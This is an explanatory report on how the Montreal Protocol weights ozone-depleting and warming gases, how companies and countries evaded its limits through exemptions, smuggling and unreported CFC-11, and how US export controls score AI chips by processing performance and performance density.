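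Two months before the signing, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) still had no groups and added every listed chemical into one total. It put halons in square brackets, which mark unsettled text, and suggested a separate freeze for them. A footnote raised the question of whether the treaty should deal with halons and, if so, how.

The final treaty put five CFCs in one group and three halons in another. Countries had to cut CFCs by up to half in three stages but only freeze halons, as Özçelik (2021) recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy, Ozone Regime Negotiations, and the Arctic*. A single total could not have enforced both timetables. It would also have let producers exchange CFCs for halons at a rate that later proved badly wrong. For example, a producer could have replaced 10 tonnes of CFC-12 with 1 tonne of halon-1301. By the 2022 estimates, that would have more than doubled the damage,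 from the equivalent of 7.5 tonnes of CFC-11 to 17.

The parties kept using groups as they added chemicals. The annexes to *The Montreal Protocol* now contain nine groups with ODPs, and four of them hold a single chemical: carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, bromochloromethane and methyl bromide. An error in the ODP of any of these four does not affect a percentage limit, as the revision for methyl bromide showed. Separate groups also allow separate timetables. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in its 2007 version, sets a freeze on methyl chloroform for industrialised countries in 1993 but no limit on their carbon tetrachloride until 1995, when they had to cut it to 15% of its 1989 level.

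### Cheaper cuts and wrong exchange rates

When chemicals share a limit, a country can make its cuts where they cost least. Suppose, using invented prices, that replacing CFC-12 costs spray-can makers $1 a kilogram and replacing CFC-113 costs electronics companies $6 a kilogram. A country that must cut 40 ODP tonnes can give up 40 tonnes of CFC-12 for $40,000. If the treaty instead required half the cut to come from each chemical, the country would have to give up 20 tonnes of CFC-12 and 25 tonnes of CFC-113, at a cost of $170,000.

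The European Community argued in Geneva that markets would best allocate the right to use CFCs, which was a scarce and shrinking resource. The treaty extends this flexibility across borders by letting countries transfer production limits to one another, as long as their combined production within each group stays under the combined limit. Reinstein says the purpose was to let companies close plants one at a time. Running every plant at half speed would have been wasteful, since a chemical plant becomes uneconomic below about 70% of its capacity.

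But companies look for the cheapest cut per official ODP tonne, and an incorrect ODP can lead them to the wrong one. Suppose replacing CFC-12 costs $1.00 a kilogram and replacing CFC-113 costs $0.90. Under the treaty's ODPs, CFC-12 is the cheaper cut, at $1.00 per ODP kilogram against $1.13 for CFC-113. Under the 2022 estimates of 0.75 for CFC-12 and 0.82 for CFC-113, CFC-113 is cheaper, at $1.10 against $1.33. A company following the treaty's figures would therefore pay more for each unit of ozone it protected. Replacing CFC-12 with enough CFC-113 to keep the official total unchanged also increases the damage, as it does when CFC-113 replaces CFC-114.

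The economist Scott Barrett raises a different objection to large bundles. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, covered all sectors and several greenhouse gases in one agreement. Barrett argues that this kept costs low but weakened enforcement, which then depended on the part that was hardest to enforce. He recommends separate agreements for individual gases and sectors. The Montreal Protocol's groups fall between these two designs. A country can trade off chemicals with broadly similar properties within a group, but it can't offset excess halons by cutting CFCs.

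### Allowances and taxes in the United States

In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that divided the United States' national limit into allowances and gave them free to companies that had made or imported the chemicals in 1986, in proportion to their business that year. Companies could sell allowances or convert them from one chemical to another in the same group, at the rate set by the ODPs. The Clean Air Act of 1990 required every such trade to leave total production lower than it would have been without the trade, so the EPA deducted 1%. A company with allowances for 100 kilograms of CFC-113 could therefore convert them into allowances for about 79 kilograms of CFC-12 instead of 80.

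Congress added a tax, partly to capture the profits companies would make as supply shrank and prices rose. The Climate Leadership Council's *What Fixing the Ozone Layer Can Teach Us About Carbon Import Fees* (2024) treats the tax as a possible model for climate policy. Section 4681 of the US tax code multiplies a base rate by each chemical's ODP. The base rate was $1.37 a pound in 1990, so the tax was $1.37 a pound on CFC-12 and $1.10 on CFC-113. Congress later raised the base rate to $5.35 for 1995, with an increase of 45 cents every year after that. It left HCFCs untaxed, which made them more attractive as substitutes.

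The tax uses one base rate for every group, so it puts a price on halons relative to CFCs, which the treaty avoids doing. Under the formula, the tax on halon-1301 would have been $13.70 a pound in 1990. But Congress exempted halons, the most damaging chemicals, that year and charged about 25 cents a pound from 1991 to 1993. The full rate, by then $43.50 a pound for halon-1301, did not take effect until January 1994, the month the treaty ended most halon production in industrialised countries.

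### The cap on HCFCs

A freeze at past levels would have made little sense for HCFCs, since companies were only beginning to adopt them in place of CFCs. In 1992 the parties instead based each industrialised country's limit partly on the CFCs it had to replace. Since a revision in 1995, the formula has been:

HCFC cap = HCFC consumption in 1989 + 2.8% of CFC consumption in 1989

Both terms are in ODP tonnes. The percentage, originally 3.1%, is small because HCFCs have low ODPs. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) considered scenarios in which HCFCs with an average ODP of 0.05 replaced half of all CFCs. Half of 0.05 is 0.025, or 2.5%, which is close to the figure the parties adopted, though they may have derived it differently.

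A country that consumed 10,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs and 200 of HCFCs in 1989 would have an HCFC cap of 280 + 200 = 480 ODP tonnes. It could use that cap for about 8,700 tonnes of HCFC-22, which has a treaty ODP of 0.055, or about 4,400 tonnes of HCFC-141b, a foam-making chemical with an ODP of 0.11. The cap therefore favours the less damaging HCFCs, as a weighted limit should.

Correcting an HCFC's ODP, unlike correcting methyl bromide's, would change how much gas the cap allows. Suppose the 200 ODP tonnes from 1989 were all HCFC-22, and the parties lowered its ODP to the 2022 estimate of 0.038. That part of the cap would shrink in proportion and allow the same weight of gas as before. The 280 ODP tonnes derived from CFCs would stay the same but allow about 7,400 tonnes of HCFC-22 instead of 5,100, so the country could use about 26% more HCFC-22 in total. The treaty's overestimate therefore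 makes the cap stricter than it would be with an accurate ODP, and companies that sell HCFC-22 would have gained from a correction.

### Global warming potentials and the Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) have an ODP of zero, so an ODP limit would allow any amount of them. Du Toit (2023), in *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, notes that air conditioning and refrigeration account for more than 80% of HFC use. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added HFCs to the treaty, weighted by global warming potential (GWP) instead of ODP. A gas's GWP is the warming caused by a tonne of it over a chosen period, here 100 years, divided by the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The treaty gives HFC-134a a GWP of 1,430 and HFC-32 a GWP of 675, so a country that gives up a tonne of HFC-134a can use 2.1 tonnes of HFC-32.

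For most industrialised countries, the cuts start from a baseline of average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 plus 15% of their HCFC cap, converted into carbon dioxide equivalents, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). Because the HCFC cap includes 2.8% of 1989 CFC consumption, a small part of each country's old CFC use carries over into its HFC limit. A country that consumed 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1989 adds 10,000 × 2.8% × 15% × 10,900 (the GWP of CFC-12), or about 458,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, to its baseline. This allows 320 tonnes of HFC-134a a year before the percentage cuts apply. Developing countries add a larger share, 65% of their HCFC baseline, because many were still using HCFCs heavily.

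As with ODP, the choice of time horizon affects the exchange rate. HFC-32 lasts about five years in the air and HFC-134a about fourteen, so HFC-32 does more of its warming early. Under the 20-year GWPs in the IPCC's 2021 assessment, replacing a tonne of HFC-134a with 2.1 tonnes of HFC-32 increases warming over that period by nearly 40%. *Ensuring that offsets and other internationally transferred mitigation outcomes contribute effectively* argues that countries should report short-lived and long-lasting climate pollutants in separate baskets, because that would make the link between emissions and temperature clearer. *Limitations of single-basket trading*, by Daniel, Solomon and colleagues, also draws lessons from the Montreal Protocol about combining greenhouse gases under one limit.

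Before the Kigali meeting, the European Union proposed a broader total that would have put developing countries' HCFCs and HFCs under one limit in carbon dioxide equivalents. A country that gave up 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, with a GWP of 1,810, could have used 127 more tonnes of HFC-134a. This would have rewarded countries for giving up HCFCs early. But GWP does not measure ozone loss, so the new total would also have allowed the reverse exchange, which only the existing HCFC limits would have prevented.

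UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) records that the European Union said in July 2016 it would withdraw this "basket" approach. The final amendment includes HCFCs in the baseline but not in the annual total, so a developing country gets the same HFC limit however quickly it phases out HCFCs.

### Errors in the weights as limits approach zero

The limit on ODP tonnes also limits the damage an incorrect ODP can cause. If a country with a limit of 1,000 ODP tonnes switched entirely from CFC-12 to CFC-113, an extreme case, it would replace 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 with 1,250 tonnes of CFC-113. By the 2022 estimates, the yearly damage would rise from the equivalent of 750 tonnes of CFC-11 to 1,025, an increase of 275 tonnes. With a quarter of that limit, the increase would be about 69 tonnes, and with a limit of zero there would be no increase.

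How much this helps depends on how quickly the limits fall. Industrialised countries froze CFC consumption in mid-1989, cut it to 25% of the frozen level in 1994 and ended it in 1996, apart from exemptions. In total, these limits allowed five years' worth of consumption at the frozen level, so the total error in the example is at most 1,375 tonnes. The treaty as signed in 1987 would have halved consumption by 1998 and left it there. By 2026, that schedule would have allowed 22 years' worth of consumption and an error of about 6,000 tonnes, and the error would still be growing. Ending production altogether therefore did much more to limit the effect of errors in the ODPs than small corrections to the ODPs could have done.

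Halons support the argument more strongly. The treaty's ODPs for halons are the least accurate among the main chemicals, but industrialised countries did not have to freeze halons until 1992 and had to stop in 1994, so companies had only two years under the limit to exploit errors within the halon group.

Other chemicals took longer to phase out. Industrialised countries could keep making CFCs for developing countries until the end of 2009, but had to cut production to 80% of the late-1990s level in 2003, 50% in 2005 and 15% in 2007. Limits on HCFCs began in 1996, and the treaty lets industrialised countries make small amounts to service old equipment until 2030, and developing countries until 2040. By then, the relative ODPs of HCFCs will have affected companies' choices for more than four decades. But the possible damage is smaller, because the original HCFC cap was a few percent of the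 CFC total it replaced.

Exemptions work differently. The parties let some countries keep making CFCs for asthma inhalers long after 1996, and they approved these "essential uses" in tonnes of CFCs for a stated purpose. A company could not convert its inhaler allowance into a larger quantity of some other chemical, so a wrong ODP gave it nothing to exploit. (Exempt feedstock avoids the weighted total altogether.)

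*Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*, a review of how regulators handle families of chemicals, puts global consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals in 2021 at 1.35% of its 1986 level.

Even if every remaining tonne did twice the damage its ODP implies, the excess would be at most 1.35% of the 1986 total.

The argument does not hold for HFCs, because their limits never reach zero. Most industrialised countries must cut to 60% of their baseline in 2024, 30% in 2029 and 15% in 2036, and may stay there indefinitely. Most developing countries stop at 20% in 2045. Ten others, including India and Saudi Arabia, have until 2047 to reach 15%, according to *ODS phase-out and HFC phase-down schedule under Montreal Protocol*, by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. At 15%, a country consumes a year's baseline about every seven years, so an error in the relative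 GWPs of HFC-134a and HFC-32 would keep adding to warming for as long as companies use both.

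## How ozone limits were evaded

A gas's ODP depends on its molecule, so no producer can redesign CFC-12 to score lower. Changing one atom would make it a different chemical with its own ODP. Blending it with another gas doesn't help either, because the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) covers a listed chemical "alone or in a mixture", along with most of its isomers. If ODP can't be gamed, a company that wants to escape an ozone limit has to switch to something the limit doesn't count or hide what it is doing. Most known cases fit this claim. The main exception is a carbon-credit scheme that paid chemical plants to destroy a gas they could easily make more of.

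### Chemicals missing from the list

A chemical that the annexes don't list counts as zero, however much ozone it destroys. In the 1990s, manufacturers began selling n-propyl bromide, a solvent that contains bromine, to replace CFC-113 and methyl chloroform in cleaning metal and electronics. A task force advising the parties projected in 2001 that users might emit 20,000 to 60,000 tonnes a year by 2010. Because the chemical is short-lived, its ODP depends on where users release it. Estimates at the time ranged from less than 0.02 in temperate latitudes to about 0.1 in the tropics.

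A company that replaced a tonne of CFC-113 with a tonne of n-propyl bromide therefore cut the damage by almost 90% or more, but was credited with a cut of 100% in the official total. The parties have never listed the chemical, and their technical advisers had nothing new to report about it this year, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026).

Dichloromethane is a bigger gap in the treaty's limits. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Communications*, Minde An and colleagues used air measurements to estimate that China's emissions of it rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. This rise is hard to call gaming, because companies used dichloromethane as a solvent and paint stripper long before the treaty, and they also use it to make the refrigerant HFC-32. Some foam makers adopted it in place of CFC-11, but much of the growth would have happened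 without any ozone limits.

The treaty makes it harder to add a missing chemical to the controlled list than to correct an ODP. The parties can change an ODP or tighten a timetable by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries, and the change binds all parties six months after notification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

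### Feedstock

The treaty's exemption for feedstock makes sense if plants convert all of the gas into other chemicals, so that none reaches the air. In 1992 the parties also agreed to disregard "insignificant" quantities that escape during manufacture.

*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the feedstock exemption to the beliefs in the 1990s that plants lost only about 0.5% of the feedstock they produced and that feedstock use would decline. Use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Reimann and colleagues put typical losses at 3.6%, with 2.5 percentage points escaping during production, 0.5 during distribution and 0.6 during conversion into the final product. They use a loss rate of 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride.

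Countries reported 1.95 million tonnes of ozone-depleting feedstock for 2024, including 343,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. At a loss rate of 4.3%, about 14,800 tonnes of the carbon tetrachloride would have reached the air, compared with 1,700 tonnes at the 0.5% rate the negotiators assumed. Atmospheric measurements support the higher figure. Carbon tetrachloride emissions stayed at several tens of thousands of tonnes a year between 2010 and 2023, far more than researchers could explain with feedstock losses of 0.5%, by-product emissions from making PVC plastic, and leaks from old industrial sites.

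Reimann and colleagues expect chlorine and bromine at middle latitudes to return to their 1980 level in 2073 if losses continue at current rates, and in 2066 if losses are 0.5%. The seven-year delay could range from six to eleven years, depending partly on how fast feedstock use grows. In their central case, carbon tetrachloride production grows by 4% a year until 2034, whereas TEAP's figures show feedstock use of the chemical falling slightly in 2024. One year doesn't establish a trend, but the forecast depends on demand that is hard to predict.

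Much of that demand comes from efforts to solve other environmental problems. Companies use carbon tetrachloride to make refrigerants that replace HFCs, which the Kigali Amendment is phasing down, and they use HCFC-142b to make a plastic for electric car batteries. Few of these companies chose their process to avoid an ozone limit, but the exemption still lets them release ozone-depleting gases without using up their country's allowance.

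### Methyl bromide under a quarantine label

The methyl bromide exemption covers quarantine treatments, which keep foreign pests from spreading, and pre-shipment treatments, which officials require shortly before export. Countries have phased out about 62,000 tonnes of other uses over thirty years. Production for the exempt uses was 8,935 tonnes in 2024, 11% more than in 2023. TEAP estimates that these uses emit 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year. Atmospheric methyl bromide had been falling since the late 1990s but has roughly levelled off since 2019.

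The United States is the only country that classifies fumigating soil with methyl bromide before planting nursery crops as a quarantine use, which is exempt from the limits. There is some reason for this, since nurseries may have to show that the plants they ship carry no soil pests. Other countries treated the same practice as a controlled use and ended it. US nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes under the exemption in 2009. Use appears to have fallen since, but TEAP has no accurate figures. The only US producer plans to stop making methyl bromide at the end of 2026.

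Among the treaty's exemptions, the one that leaves some uses of methyl bromide uncounted comes closest to gaming. A tonne injected into a field counts as either 0.6 ODP tonnes or zero, depending on how the government classifies the use, even though the gas and its ODP are the same in both cases.

Countries can also move an exempt use elsewhere. New Zealand cut its consumption of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, partly by stripping bark from logs and using another fumigant. But it also arranged for some logs to be fumigated in India on arrival, which lowers New Zealand's consumption without necessarily reducing emissions. By contrast, a system at the port of Tauranga that captures the gas after use has cut emissions from fumigating export logs by 98%.

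### Smuggled CFCs

Industrialised countries ended most CFC production in 1996, but millions of their cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and Russia, China and India still made the gas. In the United States, a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals increased the incentive to smuggle it. At the 1995 rate of $5.35 a pound, a smuggler avoided about $160 in tax on a standard 30-pound cylinder. Some estimates put illegal US imports of CFCs in the mid-1990s at 10,000 tonnes a year or more, and customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods.

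Some smugglers declared shipments as bound for Latin America and then sold them in the United States. Others passed off new gas as recycled. The treaty does not count recycled gas as production, and in 1992 the parties also excluded trade in used gas from consumption. The rule encourages reuse, but properly cleaned CFC-12 is chemically identical to new CFC-12, so a laboratory test can't reliably tell them apart. Smugglers could also add a little oil to make new gas look used. Inspectors therefore had to check whether the recycling plant named in the paperwork existed and could have handled that much gas.

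Governments tried to stop the smuggling by prosecuting smugglers, checking imports and cutting off supply. Donor countries paid Russian producers, through the World Bank, to close their CFC plants by the end of 2000.

### The unreported CFC-11

By 2006, countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, and the treaty required all of them to end it by 2010, apart from exempt uses. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) checked these reports against measurements of CFC-11 in the air.

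Scientists tracked CFC-11 with measurements from remote sites, where local pollution has little effect. They assumed that it has an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, which means its concentration would fall by about 1.7% a year without emissions. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by 0.85% a year, so emissions were replacing roughly half of what the atmosphere destroyed. Scientists expected the decline to speed up as the CFC-11 left in old insulating foam ran out. Instead, it slowed to about 0.4% a year by 2015–2017.

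According to a simple model of the atmosphere, this meant that emissions had risen from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in stratospheric circulation could account for up to half of this increase.

But circulation could not explain everything. The gap between CFC-11 levels in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air carrying industrial pollution from eastern Asia also carried extra CFC-11, which it had not done before 2013. Montzka and colleagues considered whether old foam was leaking faster, but the share of stored gas escaping each year would have had to double within 15 years, and US emissions were falling even though the United States had many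 of the oldest buildings with CFC foam. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

Matt Rigby and colleagues located much of the source in 2019. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, they combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with weather-based computer models to work out where the polluted air had come from. The researchers describe this method in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

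The increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The location matched earlier findings by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, of widespread illegal CFC-11 use by Chinese foam makers (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). Nobody has established where the rest came from, partly because large areas of the world have no monitoring station nearby.

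The emissions then fell quickly. Sunyoung Park and colleagues, in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021), estimated eastern China's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 2008–2012 average of about 7,200. Global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the exposure and the Chinese inspections that followed reduced emissions.

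Some of the damage is still to come, because foam releases its gas slowly. Researchers estimate that the unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 bank by 2020. If the delay is proportional to the tonnage, the 2022 assessment's estimate for a million tonnes implies that this addition would delay recovery at middle latitudes by roughly four months to almost three years.

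### Measuring the air

National reports missed the CFC-11 because they contain only what governments know and choose to declare, whereas air samples include emissions from every source, whether lawful, exempt or hidden. Air sampling also showed that feedstock plants were emitting more carbon tetrachloride than anyone had assumed, and has detected methyl bromide emissions of about 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year in China that TEAP cannot explain.

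Once scientists have estimated emissions, they can use ODPs to compare them. The figures below multiply emissions by the treaty's ODPs. The feedstock rows are rough because they apply the loss rates from Reimann and colleagues to the tonnages countries reported for 2024.

| Source | Emissions (tonnes a year) | ODP tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrachloride lost from feedstock | 14,800 | 16,200 |
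| Unexpected rise in CFC-11, 2014–2016 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Methyl bromide from exempt uses | 6,000–7,000 | 3,600–4,200 |
| HCFC-22 lost from feedstock | 35,700 | 2,000 |

With the 2022 scientific ODP of 0.87, the carbon tetrachloride figure drops to about 12,800, almost the same as the CFC-11 figure. A lawful exemption with no end date therefore does about as much damage each year as the treaty's most notorious violation did.

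Air measurements can show that someone is emitting a gas and roughly where, but inspectors still have to find the factory. Detection is also slow. The CFC-11 rise began around 2013, and Montzka and colleagues published their findings in 2018. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a September 2026 warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing as the monitoring network shrinks.

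Monitoring the ozone layer alone would not be enough to detect evasion. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the hole varies so much with the weather that a weak hole in one year shows little about whether anyone is breaking the limits.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The strongest counterexample to the opening claim is from the Kyoto Protocol and involves global warming potential (GWP) instead of ODP. Plants that make HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, a greenhouse gas to which the Kyoto scheme assigned a GWP of 11,700. A plant in a developing country could earn credits for destroying its HFC-23 and sell them to buyers in industrialised countries.

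A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 3% as much HFC-23 could earn 3.5 million credits by destroying the 300 tonnes of HFC-23, with each credit equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. At an illustrative price of €10 each, the credits would bring in €35 million. In a 2007 article in *Nature*, the legal scholar Michael Wara calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling HCFC-22. He put the total value of HFC-23 credits at €4.7 billion and the cost of destroying the gas at less than €100 million.

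Returns like these gave plants a reason to make more HCFC-22, or to run their process less efficiently, so that they had more HFC-23 to destroy. The extra HCFC-22 also threatened the ozone layer, and developing countries faced no limit on it until 2013. The scheme's administrators foresaw the problem and restricted how much HFC-23 each plant could claim for.

Such restrictions seem to have mattered. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied a related Kyoto scheme in Russia in a 2015 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. They found that every project destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another strong greenhouse gas, increased its output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once producing more could earn it more credits. The production records don't show why managers did this, but the timing is hard to explain unless they were seeking more credits.

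The GWP itself was not at fault. HFC-23 really does trap that much heat, and later estimates are higher (the Kigali Amendment uses 14,800). The trouble came from the way the scheme calculated credits:

credits = GWP × (baseline emissions − actual emissions)

The baseline was what the plant would have emitted without the project, so a plant could raise its baseline by generating more waste gas. A lower GWP would have reduced the profit without removing the incentive. By Wara's figures, the scheme would have had to understate the GWP almost fiftyfold to bring the value of the credits down to the cost of destroying the gas.

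The Montreal Protocol largely avoids this problem. Its first baseline year, 1986, was already over when countries signed the treaty in September 1987, so they could not raise their baselines afterwards, apart from a narrow allowance for factories already planned or under construction. The treaty credits countries for destroying chemicals by subtracting the destroyed amount from actual production, so making 100 extra tonnes of a gas and destroying them leaves a country's counted production unchanged. For HFC-23, the Kigali Amendment requires plants to destroy the gas as far as practicable.

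The opening claim holds for the weights, since nobody in these cases lowered a chemical's ODP or raised its GWP. It does not hold for a country's weighted total, which also depends on how many tonnes count. Companies and governments can change that number by labelling a use as quarantine, falsifying a customs form or, under Kyoto, producing a few hundred tonnes of waste gas in order to destroy it.

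## Total processing performance and performance density: the formulas and the thresholds

A chip designer can choose how fast a chip runs and how much silicon it occupies, whereas a chemical company can't change the ODP of CFC-12. Any vagueness in the wording of the chip formulas therefore leaves room for a lower score. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of the control, which has the code 3A090 on the US list of items that may need an export licence.

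### How to calculate TPP

The legal formula, added up over all the processing units on a chip, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Neural networks consist largely of these computations, in which the chip multiplies an input by one of the model's parameters and adds the result to a running total.

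The formula includes a factor of 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Doubling MacTOPS usually gives the figure on the specification sheet, so an exporter can multiply that figure by the bit length. The convention has to be stated because it can determine whether a chip exceeds the limit. Under the 2022 rule, which did not define an operation, an exporter who counted each multiply-accumulate once would have calculated 2,496 for Nvidia's A100, well below the limit of 4,800. Counting it twice gives 4,992, which is above the limit.

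The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits to reduce rounding errors, and these operations count as 16-bit. Multiplying a 4-bit parameter by a 16-bit input also counts as a 16-bit operation.

The A100 does most of its neural-network arithmetic in 432 "tensor cores". Each can perform 256 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second:

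432 × 256 × 1.41 billion ≈ 156 trillion per second, so MacTOPS ≈ 156

TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

This calculation, like the scores that companies and analysts usually quote, leaves out the chip's slower general-purpose units.

Nvidia's published rates for other bit lengths show why the formula includes this factor:

| A100 operation | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
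| 4-bit integer | 1,248 | 4 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| 64-bit floating point | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |

Measuring only operations per second would give the same chip a different score in every row. Multiplying by bit length gives it the same score in the three shorter formats, because each halving of the bit length doubles the rate. The same is true of the H100, the A100's successor. It peaks at about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and its 8-bit rate of 1,979 trillion gives the same TPP.

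When multiplying a chip's speed by bit length gives different products at different bit lengths, exporters must use the highest as the TPP. Nvidia's older V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its tensor cores, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. Those cores can't handle 8-bit integers, so the chip does 8-bit work in its general-purpose units at about 63 trillion operations per second, for a product of only about 500. In Blackwell Ultra, a chip Nvidia announced in 2025, the lower bit length gives the higher product. The chip performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, three times its 8-bit rate of 5,000 trillion, so the 4-bit product is 60,000 and the 8-bit product is 40,000. The extra circuitry for 4-bit work therefore raised the chip's TPP by half without making it any faster at 8 bits.

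BIS also requires exporters to use the chip's theoretical maximum rate, which it assumes to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. They must ignore "sparsity", a technique that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's H100 brochure gives a 16-bit rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which the chip reaches only if half the values in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern. Using that number would double the score to 31,664.

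### Performance density and the silicon that counts

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes all the chip's logic dies that have non-planar transistors. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current rises above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it, and the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on three or more sides. Nearly all advanced processors made since the mid-2010s use non-planar transistors.

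The A100 has one such die of 826 square millimetres, and the H100 has one of 814:

A100: 4,992 / 826 = 6.04

H100: 15,832 / 814 = 19.4

The memory stacks beside the processor don't count toward the die area because they are not logic dies. Logic dies with planar transistors don't count either, so a designer can't lower the density by attaching a large, cheap die from an older factory. AMD's MI325X places its computing dies on top of larger dies that handle communication, and all of them count because they use non-planar transistors.

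The whole area of each applicable die counts, whatever its circuits do. The H100's die has 144 groups of computing cores, and Nvidia enables 132 of them in the version scored here. The 12 disabled groups still add to the area, which lowers the performance density.

BIS introduced performance density in October 2023 to stop buyers from replacing a few restricted chips with a larger number of smaller ones. Suppose a manufacturer divided the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4 because area and performance would shrink equally. The density limits apply only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If the design were divided into ten equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,583 and escape control, but the buyer would have to link all ten to match one H100.

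### From the 2022 rule to the 2023 thresholds

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) controlled a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its processing performance, then measured as bit length times trillions of operations per second, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more, in both directions combined. The A100 met both thresholds. Its twelve links each carry 25 gigabytes per second in each direction, for a total of exactly 600.

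Requiring a chip to reach both limits made technical sense, since training a large model takes many chips exchanging data quickly. But it exempted any chip with an interconnect bandwidth of 599 GB/s, no matter how fast its arithmetic was.

BIS removed the bandwidth condition a year later. It said it wanted to cover some chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were nearly as capable of training AI models as the controlled ones. When a commenter asked for a better definition of the transfer rate, BIS replied that it was retaining this parameter, even though the new thresholds do not include a transfer rate.

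A chip is now in 3A090.a, the more tightly controlled category, or 3A090.b if it meets any of these conditions:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

The density thresholds in effect set a minimum size for uncontrolled chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs more than 500 square millimetres of applicable area to stay below a performance density of 3.2, and one with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750. At a TPP of 2,400 the density threshold drops to 1.6, so the required area doubles to more than 1,500 square millimetres.

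Standard lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, can't make a single die larger than about 858 square millimetres, so in practice a data-centre chip with one die must have a TPP below 2,400 to avoid control. A designer could go higher by combining several dies, but would have to pay for a lot of advanced silicon that did little arithmetic.

At the 5.92 threshold, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 has an area of about 811 square millimetres, close to the areas of Nvidia's large A100 and H100 dies (826 and 814 square millimetres).

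BIS set a much lower threshold in another entry, 3A991.p, which requires licences for far fewer countries. That threshold was initially 8 trillion operations per second (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022), about one-eightieth of the A100's 8-bit rate.

### Data-centre chips and gaming chips

The thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b do not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. BIS added this exclusion so that the controls would not gradually cover more consumer products as those products improved. The table shows how the thresholds apply to six Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications.

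| Chip | Market | TPP | Applicable area (mm²) | Performance density | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Data centres | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Not in 3A090 |
| L4 | Data centres | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4070 | Gaming | 1,865 | 295 | 6.3 | Excluded |
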